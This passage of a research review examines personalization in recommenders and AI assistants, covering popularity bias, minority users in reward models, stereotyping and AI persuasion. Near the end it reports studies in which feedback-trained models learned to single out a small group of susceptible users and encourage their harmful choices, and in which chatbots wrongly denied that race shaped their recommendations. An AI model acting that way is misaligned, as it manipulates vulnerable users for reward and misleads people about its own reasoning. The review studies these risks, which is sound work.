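Music research has found smaller gaps. Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, compared 3,000 users of the music site Last.fm, divided equally into groups with low, medium and high overlap with mainstream listening. The low group had the highest error with all four personalized algorithms. With the most accurate one, a form of matrix factorization, the high group's error was almost as large as the low group's (37.3 and 38.5 on a 1,000-point scale), while the medium group's was 30.6. The medium group's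 error was probably lowest because its members had listened to more artists, about 715 each compared with 500 in the other groups.

Kowald, Muellner and colleagues (2021), in *Support the underground*, limited the comparison to people with broadly similar amounts of listening. The error was still 5% higher for 2,074 listeners outside the mainstream than for 2,074 mainstream ones. The listeners outside the mainstream were also not all alike. They fell into four groups, which the researchers named after folk, hard rock, ambient and electronic music. Ambient fans, who also listened to the other groups' music the most, got significantly better recommendations than hard rock fans. Many people who look isolated from the mainstream therefore belong to small groups, and a system that finds those groups can help them. (The researchers found the groups by clustering tracks, so this is not evidence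 that listeners fall into natural types.)

Commercial services may do better than the algorithms in these studies. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) used simulated listeners to test Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, and found no clear evidence that any group was recommended music more popular than the music it preferred. However, the test measured only how popular the recommended music was, so a service could do well by recommending obscure songs that didn't suit the listener.

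*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on the idea that recommenders always push people towards popular items. The researchers tested a recommender built on the transformer, the design behind most language models. On three of four datasets, its recommendations were slightly too obscure for the average user. Pushing everyone towards less popular items more than doubled the mismatch between users' tastes and their recommendations on two datasets, although it reduced the mismatch by 10% on another. When the researchers instead estimated the direction and size of the correction for each user, the mismatch fell by 4 to 16% on all four. Giving all unusual users the same correction in effect treats them as one type.

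Data from unusual users can help other people too. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets, covering business reviews, book reviews and location check-ins. Very active users with a taste for less popular items were about a quarter of all users but supplied 38 to 45% of the data. Adding them to the training data improved recommendations for users overall more than adding the same number of any other kind of user, including equally active mainstream ones. Giving them extra weight also helped, unlike in Gras and colleagues' test. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues counted half of all users as having niche tastes, while Gras and colleagues counted only the most unusual 6%.

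### Reward models for minority users

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, asked the same question about reward models. They compared eight methods, two of them without personalization, on three datasets:

- P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. At least one user disagreed with the others on every pair of responses.
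- TL;DR contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts by five human annotators.
- Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users.

They defined a minority user as one who agrees with the majority vote less than half the time. Only one user met this definition, a reward model in Personal-LLM that agreed with the majority 33% of the time. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of the eight users in that dataset:

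| Method | Average of eight users | Minority user | Worst-served user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 40% | 40% |
| Single shared model | 72% | 35% | 35% |
| Shared model given the user's ID | 73% | 36% | 36% |
| Variational preference learning | 72% | 35% | 35% |
| Retrieval of three past choices | 49% | 60% | 33% |
| Group preference optimization | 72% | 81% | 46% |
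| User vector trained with a shared component | 84% | 57% | 57% |
| Separate model for each user | 81% | 71% | 71% |

The shared model's predictions for the minority user were only 35% accurate, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Variational preference learning had exactly the same accuracy as the shared model for each of the eight users, so its predictions probably didn't depend on who the user was. A method that places users on continuous scales can therefore still treat them all alike.

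Group preference optimization uses an extra network, trained on many users, to infer someone's preferences from a few examples. It was the most accurate approach for the minority user, and its average accuracy matched the shared model's. But it was less accurate than the shared model for four of the other seven users, and worse than chance for two of them. It also adapted best to new users, reaching 83% accuracy after 30 comparisons. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user, which resembles assigning the newcomer to a type, reached only 73%, about the same as the shared model. This may be because there were too few existing users to find a close match.

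The largest gaps between methods appeared on P-SOUPS, where the user vector with a shared component reached 86% accuracy and the shared model given the user's ID reached only 50%, a 36-point difference that Dong and colleagues highlight. On TL;DR, the only dataset with human choices, separate models were right 62% of the time and the shared model 64%. The five annotators mostly agreed, so there was little to personalize and no minority user to protect. The evidence on minority users therefore comes from a single simulated user, and it is more reliable for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

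Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", with losses of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. Their initial reward model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate models for each user averaged 82% and 77%. But the shared model, trained on the same data without personalization, fell further, to 70% and 58%. It also lost more on Personal-LLM. The losses therefore probably came from training on these preferences, which may have overwritten what the model had learned about safety, rather than from the attempt to serve individuals. Developers should still repeat safety tests after personalizing a reward model, but these results aren't evidence that serving unusual users is especially dangerous.

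### Optimizing for the worst-off group

Developers can also change what they train the assistant to achieve. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) began *MaxMin-RLHF* by showing how a shared reward model fails a minority. They trained one on two simulated groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's.

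Their method divides users into a fixed number of clusters and trains a reward model for each. It then trains one assistant for everyone by repeating two steps:

1. Calculate the assistant's average score under each cluster's reward model and find the cluster with the lowest score.
2. Adjust the assistant to raise that score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In symbols, the method looks for the assistant π that maximizes

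min(F₁(π), …, F_K(π)) − β × (distance from the original model)

where F_k is the average score for cluster k and β sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier blood test example, the method would choose the layered answer, which is worth 7 to both experts and laypeople, because each of the other answers is worth 4 or less to one of the groups. It would do so even if 90% of users were experts, although the technical answer would then have a higher average.

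Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of simulated groups, with GPT-4 as the judge. The assistant trained with the new method beat the original model in 55 to 60% of comparisons for every group. An assistant trained with a shared reward model on data with a ten-to-one imbalance won only 45 to 46% for the smaller groups. However, the new method appears to have used balanced data, and its advantage for those groups was two to eight points over a shared model that also had balanced data. The test used only 50 prompts, so some of that advantage could be chance.

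The method's larger limitation is that it protects only groups with their own reward model. Suppose a developer chooses two clusters for a population that is 60% laypeople, 38% experts and 2% transplant patients. If the patients' choices are slightly closer to the experts', the algorithm puts them in the experts' cluster, where they supply 5% of the data. That cluster's reward model will mostly reflect what experts want. The assistant could then score well for both clusters while failing the transplant patients, and the calculation would never identify them as the worst-off group. People who fall between types or differ from everyone else have the same problem.

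Chakraborty and colleagues base their objective on an egalitarian rule about the minimum utility of all *individuals*, but they apply it to clusters. Following the rule literally would mean giving each user their own cluster. If 1,000 users are equally satisfied but the system measures each one's satisfaction with some error, the lowest measurement will typically be more than three standard errors too low. The method would then keep adjusting the assistant for whichever user's satisfaction was most underestimated. *MPO* (2025) notes that even with a few groups, balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

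### Counting individuals

A fairness measure that counts individuals should start with a result for each person. To get one, Schirmer and colleagues compare the popularity of a user's past choices with that of the recommendations. They take several points in the distribution of recommendations, such as the level of popularity below which half of them fall, and check what share of the user's past choices fall below the same level. The user's error is the average squared difference between the two shares. This error depends on the user's own history and not on any group, but the researchers then average it over all users, which again can hide a few badly served users.

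Developers could instead report the average result for the worst-served tenth of users. Kim and colleagues similarly reported satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users in their robotics tests. A group average is less sensitive to one unlucky measurement than a rule about the single worst-off person, but it still needs a correction for noise. If a model predicts every user's choices with 70% accuracy and the developer tests it on 20 choices from each, the lowest-scoring tenth will average only about 52% by chance. The developer can avoid this by using half of each person's choices to find the worst-served tenth and the other half to measure how well the model serves them.

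Another option is to count how many people do worse with personalization than with the shared model. The choice of measure can change which method looks best. In Dong and colleagues' test on Personal-LLM, the user vector with a shared component had the highest average and left none of the eight users worse off. Separate models left two users slightly worse off but helped the worst-served user most. They are the better choice for a developer who cares mainly about that user, at least where each person supplies enough data to train a model.

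All of these measures can miss people who have already left. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models a recommender that keeps learning from its users, who visit more often when its recommendations suit them. When the majority's share of users is above a certain threshold, the minority eventually stops using the system, while the majority stays. The researchers also found that people with niche tastes left a real platform disproportionately often, which is consistent with the model. Average satisfaction among the remaining users can rise as this happens, because the least satisfied people have gone. To notice the problem, a developer would have to include former users in its measures and check whether the system had predicted their preferences less accurately than other users'.

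## Stereotyping and the demand to treat people as individuals

Users can object to how a system predicts their preferences even when the prediction is right. Suppose an assistant notices someone's working-class dialect and explains their blood test in very simple language. The user may have wanted simple language but could still complain that the assistant had stereotyped them.

For Rich, a stereotype was a technical device, a set of default assumptions that a clue triggered and later evidence could correct. In ordinary speech, the word is usually an accusation. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, defines stereotyping as judging someone by real or apparent group membership, which leaves open whether it is wrong. In one of Beeghly's examples, a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store expects a stranger in uniform to help. She is stereotyping the stranger,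 but it is hard to see what she has done wrong. Other philosophers, such as Lawrence Blum, think there is something wrong with all stereotyping because it fails to acknowledge people as individuals.

By Beeghly's definition, any system that sorts users into types is stereotyping them, so the moral question is when this wrongs the user. Inaccuracy can't fully explain when it does. Beeghly argues that someone who assumes a particular woman is empathetic may be failing to treat her as an individual, even if most women are empathetic.

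### Guesses from food and hobbies

A language model can also stereotype users even if nobody has designed any types. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) created 14,000 conversations between scripted users and three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). Some users began by stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, while others gave only a greeting. Each user then made six requests about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, such as bread, and others matched a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men.

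At several points the researchers inserted a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and applied a linear probe to the model's internal state h. The probe calculates a score for each group g,

score = w_g · h + b_g

and picks the group with the highest score. The researchers had trained the probes only on the users' introductions, with an extra category for introductions that revealed nothing. This avoids a problem with the probes that Chen and colleagues trained in 2024, which may have learned only the wording of typical conversations. A probe that never saw miso soup in training can't have learned to link it with race, so the link must come from the language model.

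After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. The figures for Llama were 24.6% and 0%. But when users asked directly, for example "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. Indirect questions sometimes revealed more. When one of these users asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

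The probe sometimes guessed wrong even when users had stated their race or gender. When users who had said they were White discussed topics stereotypical of another race, the probe on Gemma chose that race more often than White. The probe on Llama assigned the wrong gender to up to 38.6% of users who had stated theirs.

The researchers could partly correct this by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the internal state:

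new h = h + N × w_g

Pushing the state towards the stated group made that group the model's most likely guess in more than 77% of conversations. When users hadn't stated a group, pushing the state towards "no information" generally didn't work, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

These results have limits. The inserted sentence prompts the model to guess, so the model may not have been guessing before. The probes also made odd errors, such as classifying users of Llama and Gemma as children after neutral conversations. And few real users mention six stereotypical interests in a row.

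Still, the findings are a problem for supporters of both types and continuous scales. A language model's internal state is a long list of continuous numbers, but it can contain something that works like a type. Giving each user a vector therefore doesn't rule out stereotyping, because the model may add its own groups. A developer who has carefully tested five types has the same problem. Two users of the same type may get different answers because one of them likes miso soup. Rules against unfounded assumptions are also hard to enforce if asking the model doesn't reveal those assumptions.

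### Recommendations that depend on race

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, examined chatbots' answers rather than their internal states. They sent about 120,000 invented requests to seven chatbots, asking them to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others only hinted at it through dialect or something stereotypically linked with a race, such as a sport. The researchers then looked up the share of students or residents in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

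Open statements changed the recommendations a lot for everyone except White users. Stereotypical interests had a smaller but consistent effect, while the effect of dialect was minimal. The researchers also asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. This table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users:

| Chatbot | No sign of race | Race revealed, influence denied | Race revealed, influence admitted |
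|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |

The largest shifts followed open statements of race, and the chatbots usually admitted those. When users had only hinted at their race, the chatbots admitted its influence at most 7.7% of the time. Their denials were wrong on average, although the effect was sometimes negligible. For example, the universities GPT-4o Mini recommended to Black users averaged 11.18% Black students when it denied the influence of race, compared with 11.17% when there was no sign of race. A chatbot also has no record of what it would have recommended to somebody else, so its denial is a guess.

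Hints may have a smaller effect in ordinary use. Kantharuban and colleagues chose their hints by asking the chatbots what they associated with each race, so the test used hints that these systems were probably most sensitive to.

Removing every sign of race did not make the recommendations neutral. White users got nearly the same places whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get places with more people like them. But this measure doesn't show which recommendations a user would prefer. A Black student may care much more about the physics department than about the share of Black students.

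Even users who want a chatbot to consider their race may get a narrow set of options. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those Gemini recommended contained over 50%.

### Inferring politics from four opinions

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, would infer a user's politics. They gave it four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, but never named a party. They entered the opinions as custom instructions on one account and built them up in ChatGPT's memory on two others, then asked eight questions in new chats.

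When asked for three ways to improve America, the version with Republican opinions in its custom instructions recommended finishing physical barriers at the border, while the version with Democratic opinions recommended investing in clean energy. Neither set of instructions had mentioned immigration or climate. Answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change differed much less between the two versions.

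The study is small, with only one answer per version to most questions, so some of the differences could be chance. The researchers also measured the share of distinct words that two answers had in common. The two Republican versions, one using memory and one using custom instructions, had an average overlap of 0.23. The Republican and Democratic versions that used memory had an overlap of 0.24. Word overlap therefore doesn't show that politics made a difference, and the argument that it did depends on what the answers recommended.

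ChatGPT could have produced these recommendations in two ways. It might have assigned the user to a type, Republican, and filled in the typical Republican's other views, or it might have used a learned correlation between opposing gun control and favouring stricter borders. In both cases, the user gets the same political content without asking for it.

### Labels that exaggerate differences

Newer models have replaced those in the three studies above, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They told each model to rate texts as a member of a particular group would, then compared its ratings with those of real people in that group. The models did not have to infer anyone's group, so the test shows only how they use a group label they are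 given.

For offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, the table compares each group's real difference from the average rating with the change that the label caused in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are:

| Group | Real difference | Change caused by the label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
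| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters by about half and produced a difference for women where almost none existed. Adding the label "Black" made their offensiveness ratings less similar to those of Black raters, by 0.074 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Larger models did not respond to labels any better.

Models without instruction training did improve, on average, for every group. But they had initially overrated how offensive the texts were, and most labels lowered their ratings, so the improvement does not show that they modeled the groups accurately.

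A correct label can therefore make predictions about a person worse. This is a problem for personas written in words, because the predictions depend on what the language model infers from those words. Clusters learned from preference comparisons are less prone to it, because each cluster's reward model is fitted to its members' own choices.

### How much a group says about its members

Demographics are usually weak predictors of individual judgments. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The raters' demographics, along with their attitudes and behaviour in some datasets, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings. In a survey of American voters, by contrast, similar facts about the respondents explained 72% of the variance in presidential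 votes.

Demographics explained 2.9% of the variance in offensiveness ratings. Knowing a rater's demographics would therefore reduce the typical prediction error by only about 1.5%, because √(1 − 0.029) = 0.985. For presidential votes, the same calculation gives a reduction of 47%. Group membership can predict some answers much better than others, so a developer needs to check each use separately.

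In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict ratings of texts, using five datasets with 2,614 raters. Along with each text, the model received either no information about the rater, the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the rater, or both the demographics and the number. For raters who had appeared in training, demographics improved predictions somewhat, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made little further difference.

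Adding demographics to the text gave almost no improvement for people the model had not seen before. For familiar raters, the apparent benefit came mainly from those with a unique combination of traits. If only one rater was a Black man aged 30 to 34 with a graduate degree, for example, that description identified him. Demographics brought no consistent improvement for raters with common combinations.

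The two studies overlap because they use the same offensiveness and politeness ratings, which Occhipinti and colleagues also use. Rating a text also differs from choosing between two answers to one's own question. But Raj also found that demographics predicted little about how generously people rate chatbot responses.

This argument is strong against using demographic types to guess tastes, but much weaker against types in general. An assistant can group people who like caveats and predict their choices well, even if the group doesn't match any demographic.

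### What the demand requires

Philosophers disagree about whether more accurate demographic guesses would remove the moral problem with stereotyping, because they disagree about what it means to treat someone as an individual.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gave an influential definition in "We Are All Different" (2011). As Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, explain, it concerns the evidence that people use. Applied to an assistant, the argument would run:

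1. Users have a claim to be treated as individuals and not as mere members of a group.
2. Treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not.
3. An assistant that relies on a group average while ignoring relevant facts about the user doesn't do this.
4. It therefore fails to treat the user as an individual.

On this account, an accurate generalization is acceptable when nothing better is available. An assistant may treat a new user as typical of a group, but not after the user has made ninety informative choices. Shrinkage fits this requirement closely because it gives the user's own choices more weight as they accumulate. The account also counts against refusing to infer anything, since relevant group statistics are part of the information the assistant should use.

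Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about a particular kind of mistreatment into a general duty to be careful with evidence. An assistant that overlooks one line of a blood test also ignores relevant information, but nobody would say it had stereotyped the patient.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, starts from autonomy, people's capacity to direct their own lives. On this view, treating people as individuals doesn't mean giving up generalization but showing a certain kind of respect. Eidelson's later article *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* explains that this requires taking due account of what a person's self-defining choices reveal. For an assistant, the argument would be:

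1. People partly make themselves who they are through their choices.
2. Respecting them means giving those choices due weight and accepting that future choices are up to them.
3. An assistant that treats group membership as settling what a user wants or will do does neither.
4. It therefore disrespects the user, even if its generalization is accurate.

Munch and Knudsen illustrate the disagreement with a college official who rejects an applicant because his name suggests a group with a higher crime rate. On the evidential account, the official's mistake was to ignore the rest of the application. On the autonomy account, the official also treated the applicant's future conduct as if it were not up to the applicant.

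The autonomy account can also count against user vectors. Munch and Knudsen quote the philosopher David Wasserman, who complains that such reasoning ignores the applicant's "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". An assistant that gives someone only simple explanations because they wanted them last year may be making the same mistake, even though it used only that person's own choices.

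Munch and Knudsen think autonomy is still not quite the right idea, because locking someone up without good reason violates their autonomy but doesn't necessarily ignore their individuality. They propose treating people as agents, whose beliefs, desires and intentions explain what they do. When people act as a group with shared intentions, it can be a mistake to treat them only as individuals. If a nurse asks for a leaflet on behalf of a hospital ward, for example, the assistant should follow the style the ward has agreed on, even if the nurse prefers another. A cluster of users has no such shared intentions.

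Beeghly doubts that any version of the demand can explain all wrongful stereotyping. A version that condemns every judgment based on group membership also condemns the lost child, who, Beeghly points out, harmed nobody, showed no prejudice or disrespect, and did nothing to entrench oppression. These considerations also help distinguish cases involving assistants. A mistaken guess that someone wants a plain explanation does little harm if they can easily correct it. Steering Black users towards certain neighbourhoods in American cities is more serious, because lenders and other businesses there long denied housing and services to minorities outside particular areas. The recommendations could reinforce segregation even if many of the users liked them.

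### All prediction generalizes

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalization by arguing that judgments about individuals also depend on it. A college that admits students by their grades, for example, expects each applicant to do about as well as earlier students with similar grades. *Differences That Make a Difference* makes a related point about profiling, in which a person or an algorithm uses features of groups to predict how individuals will behave.

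User vectors also involve generalizing, since methods such as CoPL estimate them partly from other people's choices. Even a model trained on one person's data relies on their future choices resembling their past ones. Supporters of continuous scales therefore can't claim that their systems avoid generalizing about people.

Someone might object that a vector reduces a person to a list of numbers. Beeghly considers a similar complaint and replies that treating people as numbers can be fair. Anonymous grading, for example, replaces students' names with numbers so that each gets an unbiased mark.

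Although all prediction generalizes, not every generalization is equally acceptable. A user who picks three technical answers has shown something about what they want, but a man called John had shown nothing of the kind when Grundy started guessing his tastes from his name. The autonomy account therefore favours user models based on people's choices over those based on traits they did not choose.

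User vectors often do better than demographic types by this standard, but not always. If a system calculates someone's vector from the wording of their messages, their dialect may affect it without anyone noticing.

### When group information helps the user

Medicine is a harder case, because ignoring a person's group can harm them. Suppose a user types in a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre, without the rest of the lab report, and asks whether it is normal. The usual cut-off for anaemia is 13 for men and 12 for women who are not pregnant, so 12.5 is low for a man and normal for a woman.

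An assistant that refused to consider sex would give worse answers. It would also fail to treat the user as an individual on the evidential account, because it would leave out relevant information. The autonomy account gives little reason to object to using sex here, since the cut-off concerns the user's body and predicts nothing about their choices. Eidelson goes further and argues that respect can sometimes require racial inferences.

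It doesn't follow that the assistant should guess the user's sex. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' study, one scripted male user talked about clothing design, and Gemma assumed that he was a woman. If most people who discuss clothing design with an assistant are women, this guess would usually be right, but any man with a level of 12.5 whom it misclassified would be told that his low result was normal.

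The assistant can avoid this by asking, or by giving both cut-offs and letting the user apply the right one. It can do the same with an inherited disease that is more common among people with certain ancestors. Telling everyone about the higher risk takes one sentence, and users who know their family history can judge better than a system guessing from what they eat whether it applies to them. If the user has already stated the relevant fact, the assistant should use it.

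The moral objection applies again when the assistant uses the same information to predict what a patient will do. Suppose people from some group are, on average, less likely to keep to a demanding diet. If the assistant therefore left the diet out of the treatment options it gave a patient from that group, it would be treating the patient's own decision as already made. Even if the statistic were accurate, the patient would not have had the chance to choose the diet.

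## Whether finer user models make manipulation easier

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. An assistant that leaves a demanding diet out of a patient's options steers the patient without offering a reason, whereas persuasion by relevant reasons gives people something they can weigh and reject. Researchers often define persuasion more broadly. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, describes it as intentional, non-coercive influence through language or other symbols. Manipulative messages can fit that definition too, so an experiment that measures only how far people changed their minds can't show whether relevant reasons or manipulation changed them.

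An assistant can use the same fact about a user to give them a good reason for a choice or to manipulate them. If it knows someone has kidney disease, it can warn them against a painkiller that damages the kidneys. It could also play on their fear of dialysis to sell them a supplement.

Many people worry that the more exactly a system models someone, the better it can exploit them. If they are right, coarse types are safer than user vectors. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* traces much of this worry to Cambridge Analytica, a firm that boasted of swaying voters in 2016 by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The worry is justified only if tailored messages work better than a good message written for everyone, and detailed profiles work better than rough ones. Most experiments test only whether tailoring works at all.

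### Messages matched to personality

In field experiments on Facebook published in 2017, which reached more than 3.5 million people, ads matched to people's extraversion or openness got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ads. David Stillwell, one of the researchers, stresses that a single Facebook Like was enough to target someone. The ads came in contrasting versions, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, so the experiments in effect used a model with two types. Facebook's software also chose who in each audience saw an ad, so some of the difference in clicks and purchases may reflect differences between the people it reached.

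In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write personalized messages and tested them in studies with 1,788 people in total. When people saw an iPhone ad written for extraverts, the price they said they would pay rose by about $33 for each standard deviation of extraversion. For an ad matched to openness, the increase was $19 per standard deviation of openness, which could be due to chance.

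A seller would need very little information to exploit this. Suppose the average person would pay the same after seeing either of two ads, and each additional standard deviation of extraversion raises what someone would pay after the extraverted ad by $33 relative to the other. Showing each person the better ad would then earn about $13 more per person than showing everyone the same one. The seller would only have to know whether each person is above or below average in extraversion. An exact score becomes useful only when there are more than two ads, but a language model can write a different ad for every customer.

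### Debates and political messages

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate either another person or GPT-4 online. The researchers gave some opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Compared with human opponents who lacked this information, GPT-4 with it raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). GPT-4 without it raised the odds by 22%, which could be chance.

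The 81% figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data gives 49% higher odds, but the confidence interval runs from −3% to 128%. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but the researchers later found a calculation error and withdrew that statement in their *Author Correction* (2026). The results are compatible with a large benefit from personalization or none.

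Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also tested whether more detailed profiles work better. They showed 8,587 people messages written by GPT-4 on four political issues. Messages matched to the reader's attributes shifted opinion by 4.8 percentage points on average, and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Each additional attribute added only 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes were not clearly more persuasive than messages based on one.

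This is fairly direct evidence against the value of finer profiles, but it leaves room for a modest effect. Based on the reported figures, each attribute could plausibly add as much as 0.33 points, so eight extra attributes could add as much as 2.6. The attributes were also labels, such as gender and political affiliation. Nine labels together define a fine-grained set of types, which may work differently from a vector learned from someone's own choices. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced each varied group to a single typical member, which would make its messages sound stereotyped.

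In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. Some models received the person's existing opinion and their explanation of it. Others used a reward model that had learned which replies would persuade someone with a particular profile. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

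These studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. A message tailored to the wrong person can do worse than a generic one. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages matched to the wrong attributes shifted opinion by only 3.1 points. Comparing matched with mismatched messages would suggest that personalization adds 1.7 points, even though the generic messages had the highest average. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), wrongly personalized donation appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one.

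Demographics may also be the wrong traits to match. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that matching personality or moral values would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their own result does not show that personalized persuasion can't work.

### Current models and long-term memory

Newer models are very persuasive even without a detailed profile of the user. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed several models to persuade people by providing information. The models shifted opinion on British policy issues by about 14 points, compared with 8 for elite debaters. The models' advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups tested.

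The models' advantage seems to come mostly from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Giving someone more claims than they have time to check is arguably manipulation, and it doesn't require a user model.

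Making many claims may also partly replace a user model. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the explanation that making more claims raises the chance that one will move the listener, though the experiments could not establish whether this is correct. Suppose one claim in ten would move a particular person. Twelve random claims would have a 72% chance of including at least one that works, and 37 would have a 98% chance. A persuader with a good user model could pick the right claim immediately, but this would help much more in a one-line advert than in a long conversation.

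Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. Their 407 participants read experts' advice on a budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts. Some versions explained the arguments using the participant's work, studies or hobbies. In a neutral tone, this tailoring reduced the assistant's effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A warm tone removed most of the loss, but the warm, tailored version was still no more persuasive than the neutral, untailored one. In every condition, more than half of the participants who had first approved the budget later rejected it. However, the assistant told participants that it was using their background, which a real manipulator would probably hide.

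An assistant with long-term memory has more chances to influence someone and learns more about them over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long survey, and a third had neither. Personalization did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test at the end.

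People who used the version with memory did accept more of its plausible suggestions than those who used the version without personalization. The number of personal details they revealed per conversation also rose faster, which by the fifth day added about 0.4 details to an average of about three. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for multiple comparisons, so they could be due to chance. If the effect on disclosure is real, memory encourages people to supply the information that a finer user model needs. But none of these chatbots was set up to exploit anyone, and many people use an assistant for much longer than the study's five days.

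Researchers at University College London have registered a trial, *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, to test whether chatbots with memory confirm people's existing beliefs too readily. It is due to end in September 2027.

### How one crude type can be enough

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue. A model can also learn to manipulate people because manipulation earns it good feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, most users rewarded sound advice, but a susceptible minority rewarded the model for encouraging harmful choices. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and encouraged their harmful choices,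 while treating everyone else appropriately.

Even such a small group can matter. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a manipulative reply gains one point of feedback from each of them and loses one from anyone else. Using it on everyone changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. Using it only on susceptible users changes the average by +0.02, a tiny gain that no negative feedback offsets. To get that gain, the model only has to distinguish susceptible users from everyone else, a distinction that nobody designed and that is about as coarse as a user model can be.

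Coarse types are therefore not safe in themselves. Finer models could be worse, because a system that detects whether someone is lonely, proud or short of money can use a different tactic for each. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to grow if every user has a separate model, but they did not test this. The susceptible users in their study were invented characters who showed clear signs of being easily led, and susceptible people may be harder to identify in real life.

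### What an auditor can check

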